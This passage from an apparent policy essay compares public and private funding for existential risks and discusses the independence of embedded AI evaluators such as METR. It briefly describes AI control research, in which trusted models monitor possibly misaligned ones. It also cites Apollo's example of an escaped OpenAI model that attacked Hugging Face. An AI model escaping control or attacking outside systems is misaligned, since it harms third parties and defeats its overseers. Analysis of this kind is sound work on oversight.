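Companies also have too little reason to guard against the worst outcomes. If a catastrophe cost the United States $1.3 quadrillion, as Shulman and Thornley's cautious values imply, a company worth $1 trillion would lose less than a thousandth of that, because it can't lose more than it is worth. This is the clearest case of Wiener's underdeterrence. The managers would be in danger themselves, which gives them a reason for caution apart from the share price, but their rivals' haste may weaken that reason.

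### Money that does no good, or some harm

Higher spending doesn't always mean lower risk. The US was buying anthrax vaccine for its emergency stockpile when the stockpile was short of masks. Some protective work can also create the danger it is meant to reduce. The anthrax letters of 2001 led the US to multiply its biodefence budget, and the FBI concluded that the spores in them came from a US Army biodefence laboratory, though a scientific review later found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove it.

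Asteroid deflection has a similar problem in theory, since a country that can push an asteroid away from the Earth might also push one towards it. Ord thinks this is unlikely, partly because methods such as nuclear explosions are too crude to aim an asteroid at a particular country.

Budgets are therefore better evidence of what governments try to do than of how safe they make people. Of the programmes in the table, only the asteroid search has a direct measure of its effect on the risk, which is the share of large asteroids found. Spending on disease and AI could be making people much safer or hardly safer at all, so the verdicts on the level of funding are weaker.

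### How far seven programmes can support a general claim

A few cases can refute a sweeping claim, but they can't show how often something happens. NASA's asteroid search is enough to disprove the claim that governments never pay for a global public good. But if six cases drawn at random all fitted some claim about government spending, the claim could still, by the usual statistical standard, be false in almost 40 per cent of all cases.

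These seven programmes were not chosen at random, and they are not independent of one another. Congress decides four of the budgets and pays part of a fifth, and the two AI bodies responded to the same models and the same warnings. All the national programmes belong to rich democracies that publish their accounts, so the table is little evidence of how China or Russia spends money on these risks. There are also as many explanations as programmes, which makes it easy to find one that fits each case. Healy and Malhotra had much stronger data, covering thousands of counties, five elections and disasters that struck more or less by chance.

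The choice of risks probably makes governments look worse than they are. Writers on existential risk concentrate on dangers that seem neglected, so they may leave out those that governments dealt with early. These writers now give ozone depletion little attention because the Montreal Protocol worked. Climate change is also missing from the table, although governments spend far more on it than on any risk listed.

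Other omissions have the opposite effect. A risk with no agency and no budget leaves few documents to study, so besides the case of emergency food, there may be several neglected risks that nobody has counted. Similarly, Uchaev and Kvartalnov complain that security scholars have generally neglected failed attempts.

A fairer test would start from an old list, such as the catastrophes Posner discussed in 2004, and follow the spending on every item for 20 years, including those that turned out to be harmless. Researchers would also need to define "visible event" and "industrial interest" beforehand. Otherwise they could count a comet hitting Jupiter as a visible event if Congress then funded a search, and ignore it if Congress did not.

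## Where private money and work have leverage

Writers on existential risk often cite a small public budget as a reason for donors to fund a cause. Donors also need to know their leverage, which is how much one unit of private money or work reduces risk, including through any change in government spending it brings about. A field with almost no public money may have plenty from other donors, and money achieves little if the obstacle is a veto.

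### A model of diminishing returns

Cotton-Barratt's 2015 model links the size of a field to the value of extra work in it. The model is meant for problems whose difficulty is almost unknown. Suppose a solution is as likely to cost between $10 million and $100 million as between $100 million and $1 billion. Each tenfold increase in resources then adds the same amount to the chance of success, which makes returns logarithmic. The value of one more unit of work, *v*, is

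*v* = *p* × *c* × *n* ÷ *r*

Here *p* is the probability of facing the problem, and *r* is everything anyone will spend on it before the solution is due. The term *n* is how useful today's work is compared with work done when the danger is close and better understood, and *c* is how much a given percentage increase in resources raises the chance of success.

Suppose two equally important fields have total funding of $10 million and $300 million, and each tenfold increase in funding adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success. An extra million dollars adds 0.41 points in the smaller field and 0.014 points in the larger one, so it does about thirty times as much good in the smaller field.

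Other differences between the fields can easily outweigh this advantage. If the danger in the large field is a hundred times as likely as the danger in the small one, which is the ratio of AI to nuclear catastrophe in Ord's estimates, the million dollars does more than three times as much good in the large field. A small field can also lose its advantage if its problem is hard to make progress on, as with the Biological Weapons Convention, where extra money can't produce consensus.

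Crowding out reduces the amount a donation adds to a field. Suppose a government also funds the small field, and cuts its own grants by 97 cents for every dollar that donors give. A gift of $1 million then adds only $30,000, and does slightly less good than it would have done in the large field. Future public spending also counts toward a field's size. If the government will spend $290 million before the solution is due, the small field should be treated as a $300 million field.

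The model also fails for projects that are useless until they are complete. It implies that the first donations to B612's Sentinel telescope were the most valuable, yet the telescope was never built.

Cotton-Barratt used the model to compare work on AI arriving within 20 years with work on AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. His colleagues' median guesses were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that it would receive a tenth as many resources. Multiplying 0.22 by 1.5 and by 10 gives 3.3, so work on early arrival was about three times as valuable. If early and late arrival were equally likely, the result would be 15.

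That calculation assumes that extra work doesn't change what anyone else does. Cotton-Barratt also tried assuming that attention attracts more attention, so a field that grows by 1 per cent today stays 1 per cent larger. Work on late arrival then came out about one and a half times as valuable. He expected the truth to lie between the two assumptions, but neither allows for crowding out.

### What donors give

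The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a list kept by the grant-making platform Manifund, gives figures for the main AI safety donors as of November 2026. The figures total about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026.

| Field | Private money a year | Public money a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | about $570 million in 2025; up to $1.85 billion expected in 2026 | about $190 million in Britain and the United States, before Britain's October increase |
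| Biosecurity | no reliable total; perhaps tens to hundreds of millions | up to $6.7 billion in the United States |
| Nuclear risk | $27 million in 2021 | $63.4 billion in the United States, mostly for the weapons themselves |

The AI total for 2026 is too high. More than half of it is $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which covers all catastrophic risks. Some money is also counted twice because one fund gives to another, and several entries are only targets. Even so, private donors probably spend several times as much on AI safety as the British and American governments combined. The American testing centre is still short of money, but donors can no longer assume that the whole field is unfunded.

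Biosecurity funding is harder to total. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* finds that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave 86 per cent of its $34 million to AI and 7 per cent, or about $2.4 million, to biosecurity. Larger funders divide their money differently, so these shares can't be applied to the whole field.

Donors give far less to reduce nuclear risk. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022) put private grants at about $47 million a year. Funding fell from $83.7 million in 2018 to $27.2 million in 2021, according to *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on a forecasting site.

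If nuclear grants are now about $30 million a year, AI safety gets roughly sixty times as much private money. Ord estimates that AI is a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to end humanity's prospects, which makes giving to AI safety slightly better in the model. With Fodor's estimate of the AI risk, giving to nuclear work is more than a hundred times better. These results count only private money. If governments spend $2 billion a year on preventing nuclear war, through diplomacy and guarding warheads, the two fields are about the same size and nuclear work is no longer more neglected.

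### The MacArthur Foundation's exit

The MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, supplied about a third of all private nuclear grants. It gave $104 million to 87 organisations from 2014, according to *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* by the Arms Control Association, itself a grantee. In 2021 the foundation announced it would leave the field after a last round of about $30 million in grants.

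The foundation's goal was to end the production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminate the stockpiles. Its page *Nuclear Challenges* credits grantees with useful policy ideas and small reductions in nuclear material, but concludes that the foundation could see no route to the larger goal. This is a strange reason to leave by the standard of leverage, because a grant that slightly lowers the chance of war can be worth making even if the stockpiles are never eliminated.

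The MacArthur Foundation's nuclear programme closed in 2024. Evaluators interviewed 68 grantees, experts and funders for the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024). All ten organisations that the foundation considered essential to the field had looked for other funding, and nearly half had found some. Most worried that they could not keep working as before. A few grantees observed that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, partly because of limited funding.

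Toma had expected a funding gap of only about $5 million a year, because Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, planned to give around $10 million. But demand for grants still far exceeds the money available. A new group of funders that includes Longview gave $5.44 million to 12 projects chosen from nearly 500 applications, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Twelve organizations receive $5.4 million in grants* (2026). Some of the rejected applications were presumably weak.

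The evaluators found fewer resources in the field after the foundation's exit. This is some evidence that its grants had added to total funding, because governments should have replaced them if they had been crowding out public money. It doesn't show that the grants had reduced the risk of war. The exit also followed several years of falling grants, so its effect is hard to isolate.

### Four routes to leverage

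#### Paying for what states will not buy

Private money is least likely to crowd out government funding when a government has a reason not to pay. For instance, a defence ministry will rarely fund critics of its nuclear weapons, which is why Toma argues that private donors are needed as a check on governments. Emergency food research, which governments have mostly left to private donors, is another example.

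The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections in which rival AI companies would check each other for security risks. No government requires such inspections. Manifund also lists the Astralis Foundation, which pays for AI safety work and international cooperation in Asia, including China. Western governments could find this work awkward to fund.

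In these cases it is fairly easy to show that the work would not have happened without private money, but much harder to show that it lowered the risk. Nobody has yet needed emergency food on that scale, and the inspection prize has not yet led to an inspection.

#### Proving an idea that a state then adopts

Redwood Research, a California nonprofit, used donors' money to do much of the early work on AI control, which means overseeing models that may be misaligned. In one method, a weaker but more trusted model checks those models' actions. Coefficient Giving has since granted Redwood more than $70 million over two years.

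Governments now fund research on AI control too, and Britain does so through the AI Security Institute. In the United States, DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which funds university research on control and related subjects with awards of about $1.5 million. The order of events fits the claim that private work came first and governments adopted it. But officials might have learned of the idea without that work, because AI companies were working on similar problems and could have suggested it.

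CEPI, the vaccine coalition, is a weaker example of private leverage than it first seems, because two governments helped found it and COVID-19 would have attracted public money anyway.

#### Supplying experts to government

Private donors can pay to train specialists before any ministry wants to employ them. When governments suddenly wanted people who knew how to test AI, donors had already paid for some of them to learn. Paul Christiano, for example, founded a nonprofit whose testing team became METR, one of the main private evaluators of AI models. He later advised the British taskforce and then led AI safety at the American institute.

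Of the four routes, this one has the clearest link between private effort and government action, because one can name a person and the job they took. The government might still have hired somebody else. Most grants of this kind are also small and go to people who may never work for a government. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, averaging about $7,000 each.

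A pending US bill would create a NIST Foundation through which charities and companies could fund fellowships and other support for the testing centre. IFP favours both the foundation and staff loans from other organisations, but says temporary loans could not sustain even a minimal centre. The foundation could get around low government salaries, but it would also give AI companies a new way to pay for the body that tests them.

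#### Lobbying for appropriations

Lobbying has the greatest potential leverage because legislatures control so much money. Suppose a $1 million campaign aims to raise the American centre's funding from $15 million to IFP's figure of $84 million. If the campaign makes that increase 5 percentage points more likely, the expected gain is $3.45 million for one year. It breaks even at about 1.5 points, assuming the government spends the money as well as the donor would. If the increase came out of other NIST laboratories' budgets, their losses would count against the gain.

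The evidence for changes of this size is thin. The Planetary Society's campaign may have won some money for asteroid work, but Congress had several other reasons to reject the cuts. Campaigners for the American testing centre have not yet obtained a higher appropriation.

Toma makes a bolder claim for private nuclear work, listing three recent successes: the international summits on nuclear security, the Iran deal and New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian weapons. Grantees campaigned for such agreements, but presidents wanted them too. To show that the grants mattered, we would need evidence that they changed a government's position or the result of a close vote. Toma had spent many years in nuclear philanthropy, including at an association of its funders, and was arguing for more of it.

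In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone suggests looking for measures that also serve governments' existing goals, such as better preparation for cyberattacks, and having proposals ready for when an incident renews political interest. This advice fits the history of most of the funded programmes, including Britain's October 2026 package, but there is no public evidence that ministers took any part of that package from a privately prepared proposal.

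### Private evaluators inside AI companies

Donors and AI companies are also paying for work that a public inspector might otherwise do. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators access similar to its employees'. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun work on these terms. Six METR staff received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

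Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove sensitive information. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced similar agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. Each may publish independently on an agreed range of subjects, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

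Earlier outside tests usually examined a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A model may cause harm while the company is still using it internally, and a test of the model alone doesn't show whether anyone is monitoring it. Apollo's example is the escaped OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it has been preparing to do embedded evaluations.

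#### What METR could see and publish

METR had already studied Anthropic from August to October 2026, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. This matters for public testing because governments have less time to respond if AI is speeding up its own development.

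Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the cuts and say whether its findings depended on the removed evidence. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but have to trust METR's judgement of what was removed.

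The access still gave the public new information. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2, and admitted in the private version that the true figure could plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low. But based partly on private data, METR thought those models might already have passed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

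On 4 December Anthropic declined to give a British House of Commons committee the full METR report. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. METR, a private nonprofit, has therefore seen evidence about a possible danger to the public that the parliamentary committee has not seen.

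#### What each kind of evaluator does better

A private evaluator can move quickly, pay more than a government laboratory and criticise a company without worrying about foreign relations. It can also compare how well several companies supervise their models. METR, a private evaluator, can publish even when an administration wants its own testers to stay quiet.

A public institute can use classified knowledge of weapons, warn other agencies and handle evidence too dangerous to publish. Parliament can question its managers and pay for its work when private donors lose interest. Most importantly, a private evaluator can only report a problem, resign or try to embarrass the company, while a legislature can give a public body the right to examine a company's models and the power to act on what it finds, as the EU has done with its AI Office.

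### The independence of testers

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to hold it to account, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would often have to refuse the audit.

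METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, only free use of the models. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator that depends on access may still soften a report to keep that access. METR's published disagreement over the warning threshold shows that it will criticise Anthropic, though outsiders can't tell whether it would do so if the company threatened to withdraw access.

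The financial conflict is greater when the evaluator is a business. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's share averages at least $200 million a year, about two and a half times what Britain planned to spend on its institute before October. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has reasons to avoid a finding that would frighten them. Anthropic acknowledges there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

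Company money also reaches public institutes. OpenAI gave about a fifth of the £27 million in the Alignment Project, a fund run by Britain's AI Security Institute, which also tests OpenAI's models. The money goes to outside researchers, so the testers' salaries don't depend on it, but the institute still has a reason to stay on good terms with a donor whose new models it wants to test. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips for training AI, has promised $250 million worth of computing over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That is $50 million a year, more than half the institute's planned budget.

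One remedy would be for a public body to collect a compulsory charge from AI companies and use it to pay evaluators it chooses. A company could not then punish a harsh report by cutting the evaluator's pay. Evaluators would still need a legal guarantee of access, or the company could refuse it instead.

### Who chooses the priorities

Large donors can influence what governments do without being elected. Coefficient Giving, which relies mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, made about 70 per cent of the AI safety grants that Manifund counted for 2025. Moskovitz is also paying for nearly half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, so a list of separate funds makes the field look less concentrated than it is. An organisation with an unpopular idea may apply to several funds and still depend on the same few people.

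These donors don't all want the same policies. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI, while other funders concentrate on research. Legislators can ignore them, but a ministry with few experts may choose among proposals that donors have already paid to develop, which gives donors influence before any vote. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving plans to donate its shares in AI and biosecurity companies to a malaria charity by default, so that its AI policy grants stay independent of any profit. This addresses a financial conflict of interest but doesn't make influence any less concentrated.

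There is little sign so far that donors are doing so much that governments stop trying. Congress had held the American centre's funding at $10 million for years before AI companies agreed to embedded evaluators, and Britain announced more money for its institute nine days after METR's access to Anthropic became public. Lawmakers may still accept voluntary access instead of a legal right of inspection. If they do, the public will lose its view of a company's models whenever the company ends the agreement.
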